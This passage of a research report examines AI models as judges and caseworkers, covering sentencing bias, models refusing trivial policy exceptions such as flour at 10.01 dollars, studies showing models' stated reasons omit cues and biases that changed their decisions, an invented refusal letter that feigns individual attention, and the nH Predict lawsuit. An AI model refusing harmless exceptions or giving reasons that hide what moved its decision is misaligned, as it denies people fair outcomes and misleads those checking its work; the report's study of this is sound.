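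Skilled lawyers presumably win more often than weak ones before human judges too, so we can't tell whether these models are unusually easy to persuade without comparing them with human judges. The concern is greatest where people represent themselves. A model that responds mainly to the quality of the writing could refuse the claimant with five paydays because her letter is clumsy, but grant the same claim from someone who had help.

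### Unstable answers

Many of the decisions in these experiments varied between runs of the same case, as did many of the answers in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, whose questions also came from split appeals. Such inconsistency is less alarming on a question that divided experienced judges than on a simple benefit limit, but it still means that the losing party might have won on another run.

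Suttle and Lillis found considerable differences between more recent models. When the models decided the split appeals repeatedly on the facts alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer 97 per cent of the time, and Magistral Small, a small French model, 71 per cent of the time. Two runs of the same case would therefore disagree, on average, at most about 6 per cent of the time for Claude (2 × 0.97 × 0.03) and 41 per cent for Magistral.

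The same calculation affects the test in which Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the arguments. They conclude that order affects all the models, because the share of decisions that changed was usually larger than the share of uncommon answers each model gave without arguments. But this test compares two decisions, one before the reversal and one after, so its result should be compared with how often two unchanged runs disagree. For the Gemini judge in the table, unchanged runs could disagree as much as 15 per cent of the time, while reversing the order changed 11 per cent of decisions, so its apparent sensitivity to order may be just run-to-run noise. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reversal changed 18 per cent of decisions, compared with at most 6 per cent between unchanged runs, so order probably did matter. This comparison is rough, because the runs that measured noise contained no arguments.

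GPT-5 gave 200 consistent answers in the car accident case, so instability isn't inevitable in legal work. But the legal question was easier there, at least under the Wyoming rule. A court would need to measure noise on the kinds of cases it hears, because a model that is consistent on routine disputes can still be close to random on hard ones.

### Irrelevant details in criminal sentencing

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran a far larger test of irrelevant details. They took about 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one legally irrelevant fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court had broadcast the trial online. Changing 65 kinds of fact produced 177,100 versions, on which 16 models passed sentence. For each kind of fact, legal experts excluded crimes to which it could be relevant. For example, they excluded bribery cases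 from the test of the defendant's occupation, because an official's position can affect the sentence.

With the randomness setting at zero, changing an irrelevant fact changed the model's decision in more than 15 per cent of cases on average. That figure includes run-to-run noise (it is I, not I − N), so it overstates distraction. But noise alone should not make sentences consistently longer for one group, so Hu and colleagues also tested whether sentences were consistently longer or shorter, using 96 values of these facts for each model. At the loosest threshold they used, about ten of the 96 would look significant by chance. For 14 of the 15 models in this analysis, the number of significant results was higher than chance would explain.

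The models generally gave women lighter sentences when sex made a difference, and tended to give people registered in rural areas heavier ones when household registration did. Earlier research had found both patterns in human courts. The models whose sentences came closest to the real ones also tended to be more biased, which suggests they had learned the courts' prejudices along with their sentencing habits. None was close to accurate, since their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average.

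The court's level was among the facts that most often biased the models. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so the level is a reasonable clue for guessing a sentence when the crime is unknown, but it should make no difference once the file describes the crime. A model that still uses it is treating the defendant as a typical case from that court, which is close to what people fear from an AI judge.

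Most of these were small or medium-sized models from 2025 or earlier that answered without extended reasoning. Neither newer nor larger models in this sample were clearly less biased, and the one reasoning model that Hu and colleagues discuss was not much better. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

### Mitigating facts

None of these experiments tested whether a model shortens a sentence for reasons that courts commonly recognise, such as a minor role in the crime or an early guilty plea. Experiments that add one such fact to a case and measure the model's response are hard to find in sentencing, and also in asylum and child custody cases, where personal circumstances matter at least as much.

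*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) came fairly close to testing whether AI judges attend to individual circumstances. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 fictional American criminal cases, which a practising lawyer checked, and 20 models played jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views. Each juror decided the case with and without a statement from the defendant, and an expert rated the severity of every possible verdict from 0 to 15. In one case, a woman charged over hiding a murder weapon explained that she was protecting her family from retaliation. A juror played by Gemini 3 Flash convicted her without the statement and acquitted her with it.

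Depending on the model, the severity of the verdict stayed the same in 68 to 86 per cent of decisions after the model heard from the defendant. When it did change, it often rose, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a lighter verdict in 8 per cent of cases and a heavier one in 14 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash gave a lighter one in 15 per cent and a heavier one in 5 per cent. Some of these changes will be random variation between runs. Wu compares the unchanged verdicts with real jurors' reluctance to abandon a first impression, but the models appear to have decided the two versions separately, without a first impression to carry over.

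This does not prove that models ignore mitigation, because the statements mixed claims that could change a verdict, such as self-defence, with expressions of remorse, which normally affect the sentence rather than guilt. Wu found that remorse made no clear difference for half the models, which is arguably the right response when deciding a verdict. Of the rest, some gave lighter verdicts when defendants expressed remorse and others gave harsher ones, apparently because they took an apology as an admission. Wu had also told the models to play jurors with particular politics, and these jurors were more lenient towards defendants from backgrounds like their own. The results therefore show how models imitate biased jurors, and a model that a court instructed to apply the law might behave differently.

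The evidence on immigration is weaker still. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, neither of which is current, choose between pairs of applicants. It found that most of the applicants' attributes, including many countries of origin and professions, affected the choice. The models therefore weren't choosing at random, but a model that simply preferred some nationalities would have produced the same result.

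A proper test in asylum law could use the case of an applicant who gives two different dates for her arrest. One version of the file would include a medical report of memory problems caused by torture, and the other a report of similar length about an unrelated condition. Experienced asylum judges would decide both versions first. If most of them excused the inconsistency only when the report explained it, a model that rejected the applicant in both versions would have missed the most important fact in her claim.

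## Whether language models make exceptions to rules

GPT-5 got its perfect score in the car accident case by applying the governing rule every time. Courts usually want that, but Aristotle meant equity for cases where a general rule gives the wrong result. If the benefits policy counts all pay that arrives in a calendar month, the claimant with five paydays may be such a case. A model could identify exactly why she went over the limit and still refuse her, because the rule makes no exception for an extra payday.

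### Refusals over a dollar or a cent

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, compared 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with 303 Americans. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and a case that breaks it, and made six versions of each. Every participant saw one randomly chosen version of each scenario, answered yes or no and gave a reason.

In one scenario, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. Most participants (72.7 per cent) would process the return, generally reasoning that the damage wasn't the customer's fault. In another, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and doesn't want to pay more than 10 dollars, but the cheapest flour costs 10.01 dollars. Nearly all participants (92.3 per cent) would buy it. In a third, a welfare counsellor can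 give same-day food stamps only to families with a gross monthly income of 150 dollars or less, and other families may wait up to 45 days. When a family had an income of 151 dollars, 79.1 per cent of participants would give them the stamps at once.

The models mostly refused, and in many of the 60 cases they did so nearly every time. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 cases, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. One model rejected the torn shirt because "it does not meet the return policy requirements".

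People also considered how badly a case broke the rule. When a pizza chain delivered only within 10 miles, 90.6 per cent of participants refused a customer 25 miles away, but only 40.4 per cent refused one 10.01 miles away. The models almost always refused, however small the breach.

A refusal rate that doesn't vary with severity can be a sign of flattening. All 60 cases break the stated policy, so a model that checked only whether a case exceeded the limit would refuse every one, treating flour at 10.01 dollars the same as flour at 25. This is flattening if the size of the breach should matter, as it surely does to someone who needs a birthday cake. But if the rule's author meant the limit to be exact, refusing every case is correct.

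The human answers were less orderly than the averages suggest. Only about 50 people saw each version, and people refused to deliver a pizza 15 miles away more often than one 20 miles away, probably by chance. The researchers reordered the versions afterwards so that human refusals always fell from one level to the next. They criticise the Claude models because the models' refusals of the shirt return fell and then rose along this scale, but in the original order people's refusals would also have risen and fallen in some scenarios.

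Six of the scenarios vary a number, such as a price, a test score or a distance. The other four vary the circumstances, such as whether an airline passenger's father is going on holiday or into a hospice, so they come closer to testing whether a model responds to someone's situation. The models were most flexible in two of these four, the torn shirt and a driver at a red light who sees someone in trouble on the pavement. The models may therefore be more rigid about numerical limits than about other rules, though two scenarios are too few to be sure.

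### Attempts to make the models more flexible

DiSorbo and colleagues first asked four of the models to reason as a consequentialist, who judges an act by its results, or within one of two other ethical frameworks. This hardly helped. When told to think as a consequentialist, GPT-4o refused to pay an extra cent for the flour because doing so might upset the friend. When told to think about virtue, it refused because a trustworthy person keeps to instructions. Posner and Saran had told GPT-4o to consider sympathy in the war crimes appeal, with similarly little effect.

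Next, the researchers had a model work through the policy and the exception step by step before answering. They measured the average distance between the model's refusal rate and people's. If 40 per cent of people refuse and the model always refuses, the distance is 60 percentage points. For GPT-4o mini, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average distance only from 45.3 to 40.6 points.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, worked much better. The examples were the participants' own answers, either as a bare yes or no or with their explanations. The last column shows how models trained with explanations on one scenario did on the others:

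| Average distance from people (points) | No extra training | Yes or no only | With explanations | With explanations, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical to training, because a model has to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The GPT-4o results fit this conclusion, since the model improved more from 50 answers with explanations than from 303 without them, but Gemini did slightly better without explanations. The GPT-4o figures also cover only four or five scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for the rest.

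The study's most encouraging result is that a model trained on people's answers about flour also became more like people when deciding about loans or late essays. It might simply have learned to say yes more often, so the researchers compared the models' answers with people's after shuffling the six severity levels in every possible order. The true order fitted best, which means the trained models were responding to severity. But all ten scenarios consist of a short policy followed by a sympathetic reason to break it. An office's real files are longer and messier, and many contain no good reason for an exception.

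The distance measure also has a flaw that would matter in a benefits office, because it can favour a model that treats identical families differently. About 21 per cent of people refused the family on 151 dollars, so a model that always helped such families would be 21 points away from them, while a model at zero would turn away about one in five. The researchers ran the trained models at a setting that lets answers vary, so some of the improvement may come from imitating disagreement between people. With the randomness set to zero, the models nearly always gave the same answer to the same case. Even then, the OpenAI and Gemini models trained on yes-or-no answers refused only 54 and 62 per cent of the time, respectively, so the training had made them more lenient as well as more variable.

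### Whether the majority is right

The participants were members of the public who had no responsibility for the shop, the airline or the welfare budget. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow the policy more closely, and that strict adherence may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people.

The scenarios also differ in who could authorise an exception. The friend set the price limit for the flour and would presumably want it even at a cent more. The welfare counsellor didn't set the income limit and may have no power to waive it. If the law allows no exceptions to the 150-dollar limit, the 79 per cent who would help the family have a decent impulse but would be making the wrong decision. A model trained on their answers would learn the same error.

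Exceptions can also be unfair to people who never ask for one. In the university scenario, the university cannot accept applicants who score below 1,000 on the SAT, an admissions test, and an otherwise excellent applicant scores 990 after falling ill on the day of the test. Another student with the same score and the same illness may have read the rule and not applied. If places are limited, the exception may also displace someone who met the requirement. The scenario described only the one applicant to both the participants and the models.

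People may also invent hard-luck stories. The study's scenarios specify that the stories are true, but a shop has to decide whether to believe the customer. Suppose 1,000 customers each try to return a torn shirt, and 50 of the shirts arrived torn while customers tore the other 950. If one in 20 of those 950 customers lies about it, the shop will hear roughly 48 false stories along with the 50 true ones. More customers will lie once they learn that the story works, and they can try it on a chatbot thousands of times without embarrassment. Schauer's warning that officials will misjudge when to make exceptions applies to chatbots too.

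A sensible employee would ask for a photograph or find out when the customer first complained. The study allowed only yes-or-no answers, so it couldn't show whether a model would do the same. This makes both the models' refusals and the people's generosity harder to interpret, because asking one question might have changed either decision.

### Wording and purpose

According to the scenario, the torn shirt is not in its original condition, though the customer could fairly reply that it is, because it arrived torn. Shops require returns to be in original condition so that they don't have to refund shirts that customers have worn or damaged, and this customer did neither. Someone who interprets the rule by its purpose would therefore accept the return.

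*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments on whether people judge rules by wording or by purpose. In one example, a flat has a rule against shoes, meant to keep the floor clean. Dirty boots violate both the wording and the purpose, while clean bare feet violate neither. Brand new shoes violate only the wording, and other cases violate only the purpose, as muddy bare feet would. People consider both wording and purpose when deciding whether someone has broken the rule. Earlier work found that language models' judgments correlate very highly with people's, although a model's answers vary less than a group of people's.

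This seems to conflict with the refusals in the exceptions study, but the tasks are different. Whether new shoes break a rule is a question about what the rule means. In the exceptions study, the models played an employee who had to act, and they may have treated the policy as an order from the employer. A high correlation also means only that two sets of answers rise and fall together. If people refuse three requests 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the time, and a model refuses them 90, 95 and 100 per cent of the time, the correlation is perfect even though the model refuses almost every time.

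Models also differ in how widely they apply a rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models apply 56 rules written to guide AI behaviour. Most models tended to read the rules broadly. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. A broad reading could help a claimant if the rule defines who qualifies, or harm them if it defines who is excluded.

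Lawyers often discuss this problem using a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which may or may not cover an ambulance. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports early results on such questions. The strongest models partly matched human judgments and depended less than small models on how the question was framed, but they could still give an implausible answer when they had to say yes or no. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model may choose one reading of a contested word and leave out the others. A judge who asks a chatbot whether an ambulance is a vehicle could then get a confident answer without learning that other readings exist. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but the models' disagreement over the 56 rules makes the risk more plausible, since a user who consults only one model won't see that the others differ.

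### Customer-service agents in 2026

The newest models in the exceptions study, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Tests of newer models have mostly measured whether they follow company policy, and they often don't. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested agents, which are models that can take actions such as changing a booking, on simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers. The agents sometimes fail by granting a change to a customer who isn't eligible, and sometimes by skipping a required step, such as checking the customer's identity.

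GPT-5.4 scored 0.42 on a measure that counts a task as passed only if the agent gets it right in all four attempts. An agent that succeeded 80 per cent of the time on every task would score only about 0.41. The researchers then turned each policy into a flowchart and had a second model check the agent's progress through it, which raised the score to 0.62. The biggest gain was in telecoms, where the policies were most like step-by-step procedures and the score rose from 0.19 to 0.61. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also added a checker on airline tasks, using the same model as both agent and checker, and raised the scores of three models by 6 to 12 percentage points.

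These results don't show that newer models have learned to make good exceptions. An agent can grant an ineligible change because it misread the policy or gave in to a persistent customer, and the overall scores don't separate these mistakes from skipped steps. The same agent might still refuse the torn shirt. The flowchart could make that more likely, because it guides the agent through steps written in advance and may have no step for an unforeseen case.

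*DRIP-R* (2026) tested agents on shop returns where the policy was unclear and more than one outcome was defensible. Leading models made fundamentally different decisions, and each was more consistent with itself than with the others. A customer's refund could therefore depend on which model the shop used. That consistency would at least let a shop find out how its model usually interprets the policy, and clarify the wording if the interpretation is wrong.

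### What developers ask of their models

Some developers now say they don't want their models to follow rules blindly. Anthropic's earlier guidance for Claude was basically a list of individual principles, according to The Decoder. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the new version, generally favors good values and judgment over rules, and tries to explain any rules it does impose. The stated reasons are that nobody can write rules for every case in advance, and that following a rule rigidly does harm where doing so doesn't "actually serve" the rule's purpose.

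The constitution also accepts much of the case for rules. It says firm rules make sense when errors would have severe consequences, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. All three conditions could hold in a benefits office. The constitution also tells Claude to respect a business's right to make reasonable decisions about its product without justifying them, which arguably includes a strict returns policy. So it doesn't clearly tell Claude to refund the torn shirt, although it asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally".

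In October, OpenAI moved in a similar direction with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which asks for good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover and faithfulness to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that "care", one of the document's five values, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. But the passages that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* also warn against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should instead raise what the person may have overlooked and let them decide. In the flour case, that would mean phoning the friend, an option the exceptions study didn't offer.

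Microsoft puts more weight on obedience. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reported that the company's draft code is meant to guide the development of its models from 2027. The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft's main purpose is to keep powerful systems under human control, which is a more serious matter than a refund. For a benefit claim, the effect of requiring failure depends on what counts as failing. The claimant with five paydays loses only some time if the model leaves her claim undecided and passes it to an official who can make an exception, but she loses the benefit if the model treats a refusal as the safe result.

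All these documents describe what developers want, and Anthropic acknowledges in its own that Claude may not always live up to it. The Claude models in the exceptions study came out before the new constitution, so their refusals can't show whether it has made any difference. Testers could find out by giving old and new models the same ten scenarios, adding cases that fall just inside each limit, and letting the models ask a question or refer the case to a person.

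## Whether a model's stated reasons show what moved its decision

In the exceptions study, GPT-4o refused to pay an extra cent for flour whichever ethical framework it was told to use, but its reasons changed with the framework. The stated reasons are therefore unlikely to have caused the refusal.

**Faithfulness** is the degree to which a model's stated reasons are the ones that moved its decision. An official who reads a model's reasons to check that it considered the five paydays is relying on their faithfulness. But a model can mention the paydays without giving them any weight, or let something affect the decision without mentioning it. Mo and colleagues saw the first of these in their test with absurd treatments, where a model sometimes noted the problem in its working but accepted the evidence anyway.

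### Planting a cue

A tester can check whether a model's explanation leaves out an influence by planting one. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, using cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, and the explanations didn't mention them.

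In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Two automated graders then checked whether the working acknowledged the cue. One, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the working depended on the cue. The other counted any working that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", as acknowledging the cue, and sent only the rest to a panel of three models.

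| Cue pointing to the wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude | According to the keyword grader |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the question list it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic marking system expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

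The graders' verdicts differ most on the professor. A model that mentioned the professor and then gave other reasons for its answer would pass the keyword grader but might not pass Claude's grading. Someone who skims a decision letter for a mention of the five paydays is using the keyword method.

Claude judged that the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. The higher score doesn't show progress, because Young used more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed.

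Some of the switches may also have been chance, since Young ran each question only once with each cue. The models switched answers 650 times in nearly 6,000 runs with the cue about an earlier conversation, and 186 times when Young moved the wrong answer to first place without adding any text. If about 186 of the 650 switches would have happened anyway, and the models didn't mention the cue in any of those, then they acknowledged it in about half of the rest.

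People affected by a decision usually see the final answer but not the working. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the cue in about 87.5 per cent of their working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models systematically suppress mention of the cue. They may instead have left it out simply because the instructions asked them to select one answer and their replies were short. Either way, an office that stores only the final letter may be discarding the most useful evidence of how the model decided.

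### Removing a stated reason

A tester can also start from the model's stated reasons. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut short Claude models' written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

For a decision about a person, it is simpler to change the fact the model cites. Suppose a letter refuses a claim because the claimant sent no payslips. The tester adds the payslips and runs the case again. If the model now grants the claim, the missing payslips mattered. If it still refuses, the missing payslips may have been a pretext, or there may have been a second sufficient reason, such as an income far over the limit. The tester has to fix both problems to find out.

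### Loans refused for other reasons

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models did not mention, using tasks closer to a benefit claim. Seven models decided who should get a loan, a job interview or a university place. Another model read some of the applications, suggested attributes that might affect the decisions, and wrote paired versions that differed in one attribute. The researchers reported an attribute if it significantly shifted decisions and the models cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed.

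In one loan test, a sentence giving the applicant's religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, over 2,500 applications. Claude mentioned religion in its reasons in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. In one such pair, neither letter alone would have made a reader suspect that religion mattered. Claude called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in the version it rejected, but wrote that good credit outweighed the same debts in the version it approved.

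Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, and their stated reasons also usually didn't mention the writing style. These average effects are small, and some of the edits may have changed more than the researchers intended. But an applicant who writes informally might be refused because of it, be given unrelated reasons, and address only those reasons on appeal.

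In applying the 30 per cent rule, Arcuschin and colleagues counted an attribute as mentioned even when a model brought it up only to dismiss it. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast often brought up applicants' backgrounds, in one case calling them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model that named an attribute but wrongly denied that it affected the decision could therefore be left off their list.

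### Whether the reasons predict other decisions

An incomplete explanation can still be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model decided cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its decision on a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

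(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the explanation removes 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent, of their errors. The results for the models tested ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This is good evidence that models have some knowledge of how they decide, and that their reasons are more than plausible stories an outsider could have made up.

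However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could drive straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations also helped human readers predict a model's behavior, at least for GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions. In their tests with AI judges, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step working. But most of the cases in Mayne and colleagues' study came from tables with a fixed set of features, much like the inputs to a scoring formula. Good predictions in such cases don't show that a model's stated reasons would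 reveal how it treats an unexpected fact in a claimant's letter.

### Judges' unstated reasons

Human judges' stated reasons can also fail to show what moved their decisions. In the war crimes experiment, federal judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, but Posner and Saran report that the judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy and relied on standard legal arguments. GPT-4o dismissed the defendant's later good works in its written reasons, and those works had no significant effect on its decisions, so on this point its reasons matched its decisions better than the judges' did.

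In the judges' defence, some may not have realised that sympathy was affecting them. Legal reasons are also meant to justify a ruling in terms that other lawyers can check, not to describe the judge's psychology. A ruling that rests on a bad argument can be appealed whatever the judge privately felt. A model's reasons can be checked in the same way, so an office can reasonably use them to assess whether a decision is legally sound, even if they don't show what caused it.

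Unfaithful reasons are easier to detect in a model than in a judge, because a tester can give the model the same appeal repeatedly with a different defendant, while a judge would remember having already decided the case. The experiment could show that sympathy affected the judges as a group, but not which of them it affected. Posner and Saran also point out that a model trained on published opinions would be unlikely to learn about influences that judges leave out of them.

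### Feeling heard

Most claimants can't run tests and may judge a system by whether its reply makes them feel heard. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both who wrote a message and who the recipient believed had written it. Messages from AI made people feel more heard than messages from untrained humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. Wakslak said in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out".

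*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine later studies with 6,282 participants, in which every reply came from AI and only the label, human or AI, varied. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The label can't have changed how much attention went into the reply, so the feeling of being heard must depend partly on something other than that attention.

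Labelling a reply as AI doesn't always cancel the advantage of its wording. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between replies openly labelled as human or AI. In three studies with imagined situations, participants chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's replies scored more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale when students had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 points higher when the researchers used human replies selected for quality.

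Low expectations may explain part of the AI's success. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of support after minor upsets such as a rude remark, with 3,341 participants in total. People worried less about being judged when the support came from AI, and its empathy exceeded their expectations by more than a human's did. This benefit might make some claimants more willing to mention an embarrassing debt, but the findings don't show whether the debt would affect the decision.

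What a model writes about a person's situation may follow a formula. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) analysed replies to people seeking support on Reddit. In the first set of replies, 83 to 90 per cent fitted one template, which starts by restating the situation and validating the person's feelings, then gives advice or information. In a second set, from newer models, 60 to 83 per cent did. All six models restated the person's situation in at least 95 per cent of their replies. Paid human writers did so in 91 per cent of theirs, so the habit isn't unique to models. But a sentence that appears in almost every reply is very weak evidence that the writer gave this person's situation any weight. The three models in the first set asked a question in only about 1 to 11 per cent of replies, although asking is often how someone learns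 the fact that matters.

### An invented refusal

Suppose the claimant with five paydays explains them in a letter, the benefits policy averages pay over the year, and a model sends this reply:

> Thank you for explaining that you are paid weekly and that May had five paydays. It must be stressful to go over the limit through no fault of your own. We have looked carefully at your individual circumstances. Your income for May was $2,001, which is above the $2,000 limit, so we cannot approve your claim.

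The reply restates her hardship accurately and would probably get a good rating for empathy. Its stated reason also passes a test. If a tester lowers her May income from 2,001 to 1,999 dollars, the model grants the claim, so the 2,001 dollars did cause the refusal. A legal duty to give reasons wouldn't help her much, because the reason in the letter is true.

A paired-case test that changes the relevant fact would expose the problem. If the model consistently refuses both the original file and a version in which she earns 2,001 dollars every month, the five paydays did not affect its decision, even though they appeared in its stated reasons.

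The sentence about her individual circumstances would mislead her even if a policy required the refusal. A more honest letter would say that the rule makes no allowance for a fifth payday. She would then know to complain about the rule instead of sending more payslips.

### What would make a claim of individual attention credible

A company that says its system considers every applicant's circumstances should publish paired-case results from the system as offices use it, with their forms and instructions. The results should cover relevant edits, irrelevant edits and reruns of the unchanged case, broken down by type of circumstance.

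The company should also show that the system's reasons predict its decisions on new cases. Welfare advisers could read a sample of decisions, half of them with the reasons, and predict what the system would do with similar files. If the reasons didn't improve the advisers' predictions, claimants couldn't use them to work out what to change or whether to appeal. The company should report how often the reasons misled the advisers as well as how much they helped, because reasons that help on average can still lead some claimants to appeal on the wrong ground.

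Outsiders should choose the cases and run the tests, because a company can pick the edits its system handles well. Arcuschin and colleagues designed their method partly for outside auditors, who need only submit cases and read the replies. When they secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes, the method detected 85 per cent of these hidden preferences. But it needed hundreds or thousands of applications to detect shifts of a few percentage points, so a brief inspection would miss them.

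The method can't find an influence that nobody thought to test, a weakness it shares with scoring formulas. Arcuschin and colleagues let people add suggestions to the model's list. Advisers who have handled hundreds of refusals would be good to ask, since they know which circumstances the forms leave out.

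## Records of AI systems used in insurance, benefits and arbitration

Researchers choose the cases for a paired-case test, so a system that does well on them may still do badly when an office uses it on real claims. Lawsuits, inquiries and appeal statistics show what happened to real people, but they rarely show whether a particular fact would have changed a decision, because offices don't decide the same claim twice with one fact altered. In addition, many of the systems in these records are prediction tools or simple arithmetic, not language models.

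### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. A UnitedHealth company insured him through Medicare Advantage, a private version of the American government's health insurance for older people. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken spent about $150,000 to stay in the nursing facility for another year, until he died, according to MDedge's summary of the lawsuit.

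His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth let a program called nH Predict decide when to stop paying for care. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of 6 million other patients, then predicts a discharge date, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023). In the complaint, the plaintiffs call its recommendations generic and say they "fail to adjust for a patient's individual circumstances".

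If that description is right, nH Predict uses some individual facts but has the same limitation as the home-care formula. A patient who gets an infection on day 15 may need a longer stay, but the prediction won't change unless the program has an input for the infection and somebody enters it.

A poor prediction does little harm if staff are free to ignore it, so the allegations that staff were pressed to follow the predictions matter more. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is about five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could let one patient stay longer than predicted only by discharging another early.

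In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing in which each side summarised its case, UnitedHealth said that physicians, not the program, made the decisions. The patients said that nurses and physicians had to follow the program's answer and that nobody reviewed each case on its merits. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group conceded that Lokken's medical records show the fractures and that the insurer didn't cover his care after the denial.

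No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims and let two contract claims continue. Those two depend on a statement in the insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is mainly about who made the decisions, and only indirectly about whether the patient's circumstances made any difference. The insurer could arguably comply with that wording by having a physician approve every prediction without opening the file, and would breach it if a program made the decisions alone, even if the program took every relevant fact into account.

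The lawsuit may still produce useful evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgment, and how the company evaluated and paid staff. But UnitedHealth can withhold the program's data, rules and source code, so the patients' experts probably won't be able to run paired cases through it.

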